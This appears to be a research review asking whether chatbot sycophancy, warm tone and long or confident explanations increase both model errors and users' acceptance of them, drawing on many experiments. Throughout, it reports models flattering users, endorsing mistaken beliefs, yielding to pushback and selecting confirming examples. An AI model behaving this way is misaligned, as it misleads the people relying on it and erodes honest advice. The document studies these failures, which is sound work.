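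The imagined dilemmas come close to testing errors and trust together, because the sycophantic reply was wrong by the crowd's standard and people both trusted it more and moved towards it. But the comparison reply was right by that standard. Nobody read a wrong reply that went against the user, such as one blaming somebody the crowd had cleared, so the experiments can't show whether people accept flattering errors more readily than unflattering ones. The datasets Berger and colleagues pooled suggest they do, since people rejected most of the wrong advice that contradicted their first judgement. In the live chats, no crowd had judged the conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been in the right.

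Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so they compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Participants may have rated the disapproving chatbot lower than they would have rated a neutral one, rather than rating the approving chatbot higher. Naveed and Fain's ratings look more like a penalty for disagreeing, because the objective persona scored lower and extra flattery didn't raise scores.

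### When agreement puts people off

Some experiments find that sycophancy lowers trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer and then consulted either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. The chatbot was required for the first question and optional for the other two. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it throughout. With the sycophantic version, 29 of 50 did.

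This is a large difference in behaviour, but it didn't necessarily protect people from errors. The sycophantic chatbot repeated the participant's own guess, so someone who ignored it and kept a wrong guess was as wrong as someone who trusted it. Trust ratings for the sycophantic version fell significantly only among people who learned the correct answers along the way. Among those who did not, 16 followed the chatbot on all three questions, yet 15 of them said afterwards that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

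Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, so the experiment shows how people react to obvious flattery. Some participants blamed the odd behaviour on the prompt they had to paste in, which drew attention to their own beliefs. Carro also excluded 70 people, 41 percent of participants, in some cases because the custom chatbot had given them accurate answers instead of agreeing.

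Subtler agreement can have the opposite effect, as Sun and Wang (2025) found in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and did so either with praise or in a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
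|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot agreed with participants and complimented them, it sounded fake, and 26 people complained, one of them comparing it to a "yes man". Agreement in a neutral tone sounded sincere. One participant in that group thought the chatbot had agreed because he was "making good points", though it had been instructed to agree. Sun and Wang conclude that trust followed the same pattern, but they infer this from a statistical model in which the chatbot's behavior affects trust by changing how authentic it seems, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference in trust. The experiment also measured opinions about self-driving cars, a topic with no settled answer, and those opinions hardly changed.

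*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The 1,500 participants made choices in tasks such as investing, forecasting and sharing money, with one of the two chatbots or none. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models.

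These results fit together if trust rises as a chatbot stops contradicting people, levels off near the agreeableness of ordinary products, and falls when the flattery becomes obvious. The five-level validation study showed a similar rise and fall. Errors, however, keep rising with sycophancy. Making a blunt model agreeable may therefore raise both errors and trust, while making an agreeable model fawning may raise errors and lower trust.

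### What novices did with bad advice

Most of this evidence on trust consists of ratings, but Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) observed people's behavior in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. If a student misdiagnosed the problem, the highly sycophantic chatbot endorsed the diagnosis and the other corrected it.

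With the sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 5 percent of the possible improvement in the program's performance, which was not distinguishable from no improvement, compared with 49 percent with the less sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues coded each stretch of work by whether the student acted on good or bad advice. Students spent 47 percent of their time acting on unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent with the less sycophantic one. One student spent several turns debugging irrelevant code after the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

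The students relied on the two chatbots about equally often overall and rated them as equally reliable, so the result above doesn't prove that sycophancy made them more trusting. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more bad advice to rely on. If students were equally likely to accept a given piece of bad advice from either chatbot, sycophancy raised only the errors, and the joint failures rose in proportion. The published comparison doesn't show whether they were, because the less sycophantic chatbot gave so little bad advice that few students had a chance to accept any.

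The study is small, and its students were beginners who worked for 10 to 15 minutes on each program. The researchers also asked students to write down their theories before consulting the chatbot, so that misconceptions would come up. In pilot sessions, people had asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots behaved much alike.

### Does noticing the flattery protect people?

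Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Some noticed a difference but blamed themselves for asking the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", perhaps because the models tended to express approval in measured language. Participants in Carro's experiment, however, could see that the chatbot was echoing them. Whether users notice the flattery therefore explains much of the disagreement about trust ratings.

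It explains much less about whether people are swayed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that always took their side to discuss a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but they were about as sure of being in the right, and about as reluctant to make amends, as people who saw no banner. The results don't rule out a small benefit, and reading a general warning is not the same as noticing that a chatbot is flattering you.

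In the added experiment in the *Science* paper, participants trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but the advice changed their judgements just as much. Some people also followed Carro's chatbot while calling it unreliable. A fall in trust therefore may not mean that users have begun to reject errors.

People who notice sycophancy also differ in how they feel about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9 percent of the online discussions it covers, and were positive about it in 10 percent. Users reported a problem with trust in only 1.3 percent.

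### The user's own belief as the common cause

Sycophantic models err more when the user is mistaken. The four personas that Naveed and Fain built were equally accurate until a user argued with them, and the two chatbots in the debugging study gave answers of similar quality to open questions. The user's false belief may therefore be the real common cause. It prompts the model's error and makes the user more likely to accept it, because people seldom look for faults in an answer they already believe.

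Models seem to be swayed by a user's mistaken claim even when there is no one to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often switched to that option when the user made the claim, and more often when the researchers attributed it to an expert or a reference work. The user's claim misled the models by a similar amount when the researchers told them that only an independent grader, and never the user, would see the answer. The models seem to treat what the user says as evidence and give it too much weight.

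A user's wrong explanation can mislead a model more than a wrong answer alone. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models on 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers. Accuracy fell by 11 percent in relative terms when the user suggested an intuitive but wrong number, and by 34 percent when the user offered a wrong explanation written by another language model. People who ask one chatbot to check another's mistaken explanation would be giving it this kind of argument.

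There is less direct evidence that a false belief makes users accept the resulting error, but it would be surprising if it did not. One student in the debugging study wrongly believed that their model was not "overfitting", or memorising its training examples. When the less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was, the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. The student would presumably not have resisted a chatbot that endorsed the mistake.

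An invented example shows how a false belief would affect the arithmetic:

| Conversation | Share | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no false belief | 80% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| User has a false belief | 20% | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| All conversations | 100% | 10% | 50% (simple average) | 7% |

The 50 percent is the acceptance rate an experimenter would find by showing wrong answers to a representative sample of users. Multiplying it by the error rate predicts that users will accept a wrong answer in 5 percent of conversations, but the true rate is 7 percent. If the model ignored users' beliefs and erred 5 percent of the time with everyone, both rates would be 2.5 percent. The false belief makes users less critical whatever the model does, but when the model is sycophantic, the belief also causes errors, which links the two failures.

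So sycophancy can make multiplication misleading without increasing anyone's trust in the chatbot, simply by shifting errors to the people least likely to catch them. Flat trust ratings, like those in the debugging study, therefore can't rule out a common cause. Because every product has some users who hold false beliefs and others who don't, this link should be visible within a single chatbot's conversations, unlike the effect of a uniform style.

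### How a sensible user can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical user who treats its examples as independent evidence. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

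Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20 and may repeat. The true rule then allows 1,000 sequences, and the narrower rule, which the user has guessed, allows eight. A chatbot that knows the guess offers 8, 10, 12. If this example were drawn at random from the sequences a rule allows, its chance would be 1 in 8 under the narrower rule and 1 in 1,000 under the true one, making it 125 times as likely under the user's guess. A user who began by thinking the two rules equally likely, and who assumes the example was random, should now be more than 99 percent sure of the wrong rule. The reasoning is sound except for that assumption, because the chatbot picked the example to fit the guess.

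Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people. When the chatbot offered random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With default GPT-5.1, only 5.9 percent did, about as few as with a chatbot told to confirm participants' guesses. Participants using default GPT-5.1 also became more confident. Every sequence from the confirming chatbot was supposed to be a true example of the rule, so a grader checking for false statements would have found nothing wrong. Counting model errors and how often people accept them will miss cases in which a chatbot misleads people through its choice of true statements.

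### Would the user have been wrong anyway?

The joint failure rate counts in full the cases where the user already held the false belief, even though the chatbot may only have failed to correct it. Most of the experiments on sycophancy lack a comparison group without AI, so they can't show how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. They asked people which way they were leaning before each decision, then measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up. The ordinary chatbot made 63 percent more arguments for the user's side than against it. AI advice still brought people closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers who made predictions had expected it to drive them further apart. It also made answers slightly more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Even the more sycophantic chatbot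 left people no further apart than if they had used no AI.

Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the answer. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, and in the debugging study sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users. This is good evidence that ordinary sycophantic advice does not usually leave people worse off than no advice. It does not show that errors and acceptance are independent, because people can make better decisions on average and still accept most of the errors that match their own.

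How often a false belief produces an error also depends on the model. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21 percent, although half of those suggestions were correct. In November 2026, TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* described an informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, insisted that Sydney was the capital of Australia and that 51 was a prime number, and the model kept to the correct answer through three rounds of pressure on each. He then played a man who had missed a friend's birthday dinner. GPT-6 told him he was more in the wrong, but after two objections that added no new facts about the dinner, it said he was "only slightly" so. A few chats prove little, but they suggest that a model can hold firm on facts and still give way when judging a user's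 conduct, where there is no answer to look up.

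## Does a warm tone raise both errors and trust?

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, so warmth might increase both its errors and users' acceptance of its answers, even when users hold no false belief. The largest experiment on errors found that warmer models are wrong more often, though researchers have since disputed how much of this is due to warmth. The main evidence on acceptance is a single experiment with a wide margin of uncertainty.

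### Five models made friendlier

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content and facts. They then *fine-tuned* five models, which means they trained the finished models further, on the rewritten replies. The five were GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and one model each from Mistral and from Alibaba's Qwen family.

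To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers scored text by how likely it was to follow a phrase like "my friend said" rather than "the stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

Each model answered the same questions before and after warmth training: 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

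The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for model and task. The range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the questions, as a real user might. The gap between the warm and original models changed with what the user disclosed:

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
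|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Because the original models also erred more when the user stated a false belief, the table shows only what warmth added. About two thirds of the gap was there even when the user expressed no belief, so warmth did more than make the models sycophantic.

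Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths, and a model that learns warm wording from human text may also learn the softening. The researchers are less sure how large the effect is in real products, because companies may train personalities with more sophisticated methods and it may be rare for users to share something personal while asking a factual question.

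### Was it the warmth or the training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. They first gave the warm models standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Scores hardly changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards.

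Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This tested whether retraining on these conversations raised error rates regardless of tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of conditions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, ran this control on only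 two models. The published version added GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that warm wording mattered, but cold training is not a neutral comparison. Directness and concision may help a model answer correctly, which would make warmth look worse than it is. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version because training was unstable. A lower learning rate may do less damage to a model whatever the style.

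Finally, they instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Errors tended to rise, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. Accuracy fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. A written instruction is an easy and common way to set a chatbot's tone, so this weaker effect may be more relevant to many products.

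### The missing control

None of these controls trained a model on the conversations in their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did so. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version of each model learned from warm rewrites and another from the unaltered replies. On three question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues had also used, the average changes in accuracy across the three models were:

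| Question set | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The warm models got worse by roughly as much as Ibrahim and colleagues had found, but so did the neutral ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

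The mismatch can't easily explain why cold training on the same kind of chats did so little harm. Model size may be part of the reason. The models Shi and colleagues fine-tuned have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while the smallest model to receive cold training has 32 billion. The original experiment included one model of about 8 billion parameters, and it was the only one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations and asked mostly multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely.

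Much of the loss of accuracy that seems to come from warmth in small models may therefore be ordinary damage from training, but the cold control still suggests that warmth is responsible in larger models. Neither team gave a larger model neutral training, which would be the fairest comparison.

Shi and colleagues did find some harm from warmth. They trained the same three models on two versions of a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched its tone to the subject, for instance by being direct about mathematics and firm with users who wanted agreement. Accuracy on trivia and misconceptions barely fell with the warm version. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, the uniformly warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than those with a varied tone. The firmness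 in the varied examples may account for some of that difference.

Instructions to be warm also had uneven effects in their tests. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73 to 62 percent when it was told to be warm in every reply. The same instruction halved the Llama model's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on school mathematics from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the long, detailed prompt led it to work through the problems. The effect of a warm instruction on one model and task therefore does not reliably predict its effect on others.

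### Evidence from newer models

All five models in the original experiment date from 2024 and are far behind those now in use. Two of the three models that Shi and colleagues retrained are newer, but they are small. The closest evidence from a more recent commercial model comes from Naveed and Fain, who used instructions rather than fine-tuning to give it four personas. With the supportive persona, the model yielded to false claims more often than it did at baseline, but the instructions asked it to be both supportive and agreeable, so the result can't be attributed to warmth alone.

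*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models by having them play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. It measured how agreeable each character was, then had users state opinions and invite the character to agree. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters agreed less often. Most models agreed less when playing almost any character than they did by default. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for agreement without a character and averaged 0.05 with one.

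These results provide little evidence about errors, because most of the prompts were opinions with no correct answer. Some correlation with agreement is also unsurprising, because an agreeable character avoids conflict almost by definition.

Warmth and sycophancy seem to be entangled inside models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used steering, which pushes a model towards or away from a trait by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the overlap between the two traits was removed from the warmth adjustment. Training a model to be warm may therefore also make it somewhat sycophantic, even if the training examples contain no sycophancy.

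### Do people accept more errors from a warm chatbot?

The main experiments on errors involved no users. Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm tone raises trust. Besides varying whether the answers were correct, they randomly assigned 199 participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To make the warm answers, they had the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional language, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer to continue at the end. The factual content stayed the same, so only tone could explain a difference between the groups. Participants could also use a web search button and any other source.

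The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Suppose someone has an even chance of going along with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot. The estimate implies a 67 percent chance with the warm one, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 52 to 80 percent. This was the only one of eight outcomes on which warmth had a statistically significant effect. The odds ratios below follow from the published estimates, and a ratio of 1 means no difference:

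| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer, all questions | 1.6 | 0.94 to 2.7 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.3 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.89 to 1.6 |
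| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.5 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 | 0.28 to 5.8 |
| Opened any other website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.1 |

The estimated effects for wrong and right answers are almost the same, and the gap between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, although Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect for wrong answers reached significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, which is enough to meet the part of the common-cause test that concerns acceptance.

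People agreed with more wrong answers but did not clearly get more questions wrong. Both can be true because each question had four options, three of them wrong, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The estimate for accuracy also points towards harm but is too imprecise to establish it.

The intervals for checking behaviour are even wider. They are consistent with warmth making people much less or much more likely to open another website, so they don't show that warmth has no effect on checking.

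Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth "indirect" because it appeared only in which answer people settled on when the chatbot was wrong. Warmth did not measurably change whether people checked answers or how many they got right. Their explanation is that participants who found conflicting sources felt unsure, and a friendly tone then swayed them towards the chatbot without their noticing. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided whom to believe, and four of them disliked it.

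This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not measure whether a participant had found conflicting sources, or whether warmth had more effect on those who had. They did measure the effect of warmth on agreement directly, by randomising the tone and counting participants' choices.

Two details of the experiment probably made the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. First, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. Second, the researchers excluded people who rushed through the survey and agreed with the chatbot every time. They had good reason to suspect these people weren't trying, but in everyday use such people would be among the most likely to accept an error. Most people who opened the survey also quit when they were required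 to install a browser extension that tracked the pages they visited, and it's hard to say which way that biases the result.

### The extroverted financial adviser

Yazan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people trusted a friendlier adviser more even though its guidance was worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 31 people each consult two versions of a Llama chatbot about which stocks to buy, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious personality. Participants played an investor with set goals, discussed four stocks with each adviser and ranked them. A financial expert had already ranked the same stocks for each investor.

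Participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the expert's after they talked to the conscientious adviser, and 0.12 after they talked to the extroverted one. Takayanagi and colleagues found that the extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over the drawbacks of an investment.

The result for trust is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Across all participants, "emotional trust" (how content they felt relying on the adviser) averaged 5.15 out of 7 for the extroverted version and 5.04 for the conscientious one, a difference well within chance. The difference was significant only among participants whose goals both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 compared with 4.71). Trust in the adviser's competence did not differ between the two in either analysis. The clearest finding was that people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser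 again.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns warmth. The researchers made the extroverted adviser more agreeable and more open, but they also made it less conscientious, which alone might explain the poor guidance. The rankings also don't show whether a participant ranked the stocks badly because the adviser was wrong and they believed it, or because it was right and they ignored it. The experiment is suggestive because the same people received both the worse guidance and the friendlier manner, but it doesn't measure how often they accepted a wrong answer.

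### When warmth changes feelings but not decisions

Other research gives reason to doubt that liking a chatbot leads people to accept its answers. Two members of the same team had earlier studied how customers respond to chatbots with different conversational styles. Yazan and colleagues report that warmth lowered customers' perceived risk but did not increase their acceptance of the chatbot. Acceptance there meant willingness to adopt the technology, so this result doesn't contradict the later finding about wrong answers.

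In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a real donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative. Donations did not differ between the three groups, even though the AI advisers shared more facts and gave more reasons than the human ones. This is weak evidence about whether an adviser's tone makes people accept errors, because advice with no overall effect leaves little room for tone to matter, and because there is no correct amount to give.

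The effect of a warm tone may also depend on whether the model agrees with the user. In the self-driving car experiment, the chatbot sounded fake when it combined praise with agreement. A warm model that has also become sycophantic might therefore make some users wary, which would weaken the link between its errors and users' acceptance of them.

### Joining the two halves

The evidence that warmth causes errors and the evidence that it makes people accept them come from separate experiments, with different models, questions and kinds of warmth. An invented example shows what would happen if both effects applied to the same chatbot. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 15 percent of its answers wrong and users accept half of those, so 7.5 percent of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. If warmth added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate and doubled the odds that users accept a wrong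 answer, 22.4 percent of answers would be wrong and users would accept 67 percent of those. About 15 percent of all answers would then be both wrong and accepted, twice the share for the neutral chatbot.

If half of the conversations were warm, multiplying the average rates would give a joint rate of 11.0 percent, close to the true rate of 11.3 percent. But if every conversation were warm, an estimate based on neutral answers would be half the true rate.

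That doubling isn't a reliable forecast. Yazan and colleagues had a neutral chatbot's wrong answers reworded, whereas a model trained to be warm makes new errors. Some of these may be easy to spot, but those that agree with what the user already believes are probably harder to spot than any error in the six questions. Yazan and colleagues also chose questions on which sources conflict, where tone may sway people more than it would on a simple fact.

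How often the two failures coincide may also depend on the user's mood. Warm models did especially badly when users expressed sadness, but the experiment on acceptance did not cover mood. The failures would coincide more often than the example implies if sad users are also more likely than others to believe a kind reply, and less often if they are warier.

The two experiments do support the idea that warmth can increase model errors and can increase user overtrust, as a common cause would have to. A direct test would randomly assign people to an original model or its warm version, let each model answer in its own words, and count how many wrong answers people accepted from each. Some participants would need to start with a false belief or in low spirits, because the warm models made the most extra errors under those conditions.

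## Do fluent, confident and well-explained answers raise both errors and trust?

Long answers, a confident tone and stated reasons can make a chatbot convincing even when it isn't friendly or agreeing with anyone. Experiments show that all three can make people more confident in an answer, but there is much less evidence that any of them makes the answer more likely to be wrong.

A feature that makes people accept more answers without affecting errors is not a common cause, because it only raises trust. A newsreader with a deep, steady voice may be more believable than a colleague reading the same script, but the voice doesn't change how many mistakes the script contains. Such a feature can still do harm, because it leads people to accept more of the existing mistakes.

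Length, confidence and explanation tend to occur together, so comparing polished answers with plain ones can't show which one matters. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia could reply "Canberra", "I'm sure it's Canberra", or "Canberra, which the founders chose as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne". The last reply includes an explanation, but it is also the longest.

### Longer answers

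*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length and stated confidence of AI answers separately. Three language models from OpenAI and Google answered exam or trivia questions. The researchers then had each model present its chosen answer in nine ways, combining a long explanation, a short one or none with a statement that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. In all, 179 people each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

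People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was long than when it was short. The data were 25 times as likely if length affected their estimates as if it didn't. But the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, someone guessing would rate the right one higher half the time. Participants did so 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, which is no real difference.

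The models' explanations were a worse guide to which answers were right than the probabilities the models assigned internally, which chatbot users don't normally see. Those probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59 or 60 percent of the time.

These estimates are closer to trust ratings than to measures of acceptance. On the exam questions, however, participants also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82 percent of the time. Most had little relevant knowledge of their own. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

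Because the models chose their answers before writing the explanations, the experiment can't show whether length affects errors. The nearest evidence comes from the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, where a check on length found that longer replies were slightly less likely to be wrong. If that holds generally, length raises trust and is associated with fewer errors.

The result also depends on what counts as one error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest treating a long response as wrong if it contains at least one falsehood. By that standard, longer answers tend to be wrong more often simply because they contain more claims. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with three claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error and one with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance. Length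 could then be a common cause of errors and acceptance even if each claim is as reliable as before. This matters much more for a user who relies on the whole answer, such as someone pasting it into a report, than for one who acts on a single claim.

### Explanations

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were also more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. Participants saw an AI's answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong. They had finished secondary school but weren't expected to be able to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Five groups of about 25 people saw different explanations.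 The acceptance rates below follow from the published figures:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations and reasoning make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The rates for wrong answers only weakly support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. Each group made fewer than 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a difference of 2 or even 5 points. Participants may have learned something useful from the reasoning. Palod and colleagues report that earlier research by Kim and colleagues,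 which used easier general-knowledge questions, did find that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how people respond to flawed AI explanations. They paired each of 400 moral scenarios, made up of a picture and a short text, with an AI's verdict on whether the conduct shown was acceptable. The explanation for the verdict was either sound or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

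Participants reported an error in 69 percent of the explanations with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail and only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 16 percent of the sound explanations. Their ratings depended heavily on whether they had noticed the flaw:

| Explanation | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.21 | 3.23 |
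| Flawed, and the participant missed it | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Flawed, and the participant reported it | 3.30 | 1.99 |

People who missed the flaw in an explanation trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound one. They apparently lacked even a vague suspicion that might have protected them. But the researchers did not control who noticed the flaws, and people who already agreed with a verdict may have read the reasoning less carefully. The trust ratings also don't show how often people accepted wrong answers, because a flawed explanation can accompany a correct verdict, and Park and colleagues averaged the ratings across correct and incorrect verdicts.

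Park and colleagues also examined explanations that six models had written without planted flaws. Missing steps were the most common problem in these explanations and the one participants were worst at noticing. Participants overlooked 61 percent of missing steps, but the average would be 42 percent if all three flaws were equally common. That average therefore underestimates how often people would overlook flaws in real explanations.

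None of this shows that explaining an answer makes it wrong. An explanation written after the model has chosen its answer can't change that answer, but reasoning written beforehand can, and may well improve it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered either 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning of this kind may make users more likely to accept answers while reducing errors, whereas a shared cause of errors and overtrust would increase both.

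People may not need much persuading to rely on AI. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on a language model's advice 83 percent of the time from the first trial. Those who got no feedback were persuaded as easily by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. Other participants, who did get feedback, adjusted their reliance in the same way whether they received fixed hints or open-ended advice. People's expectations of AI may therefore matter more than the quality of its arguments.

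### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues found that, for all three models, people rated answers that began "I am sure" as much more likely to be correct than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and rated those that began "I am not sure" lowest. People understand such phrases, so confident wording would do little harm if models used it only when they were likely to be right.

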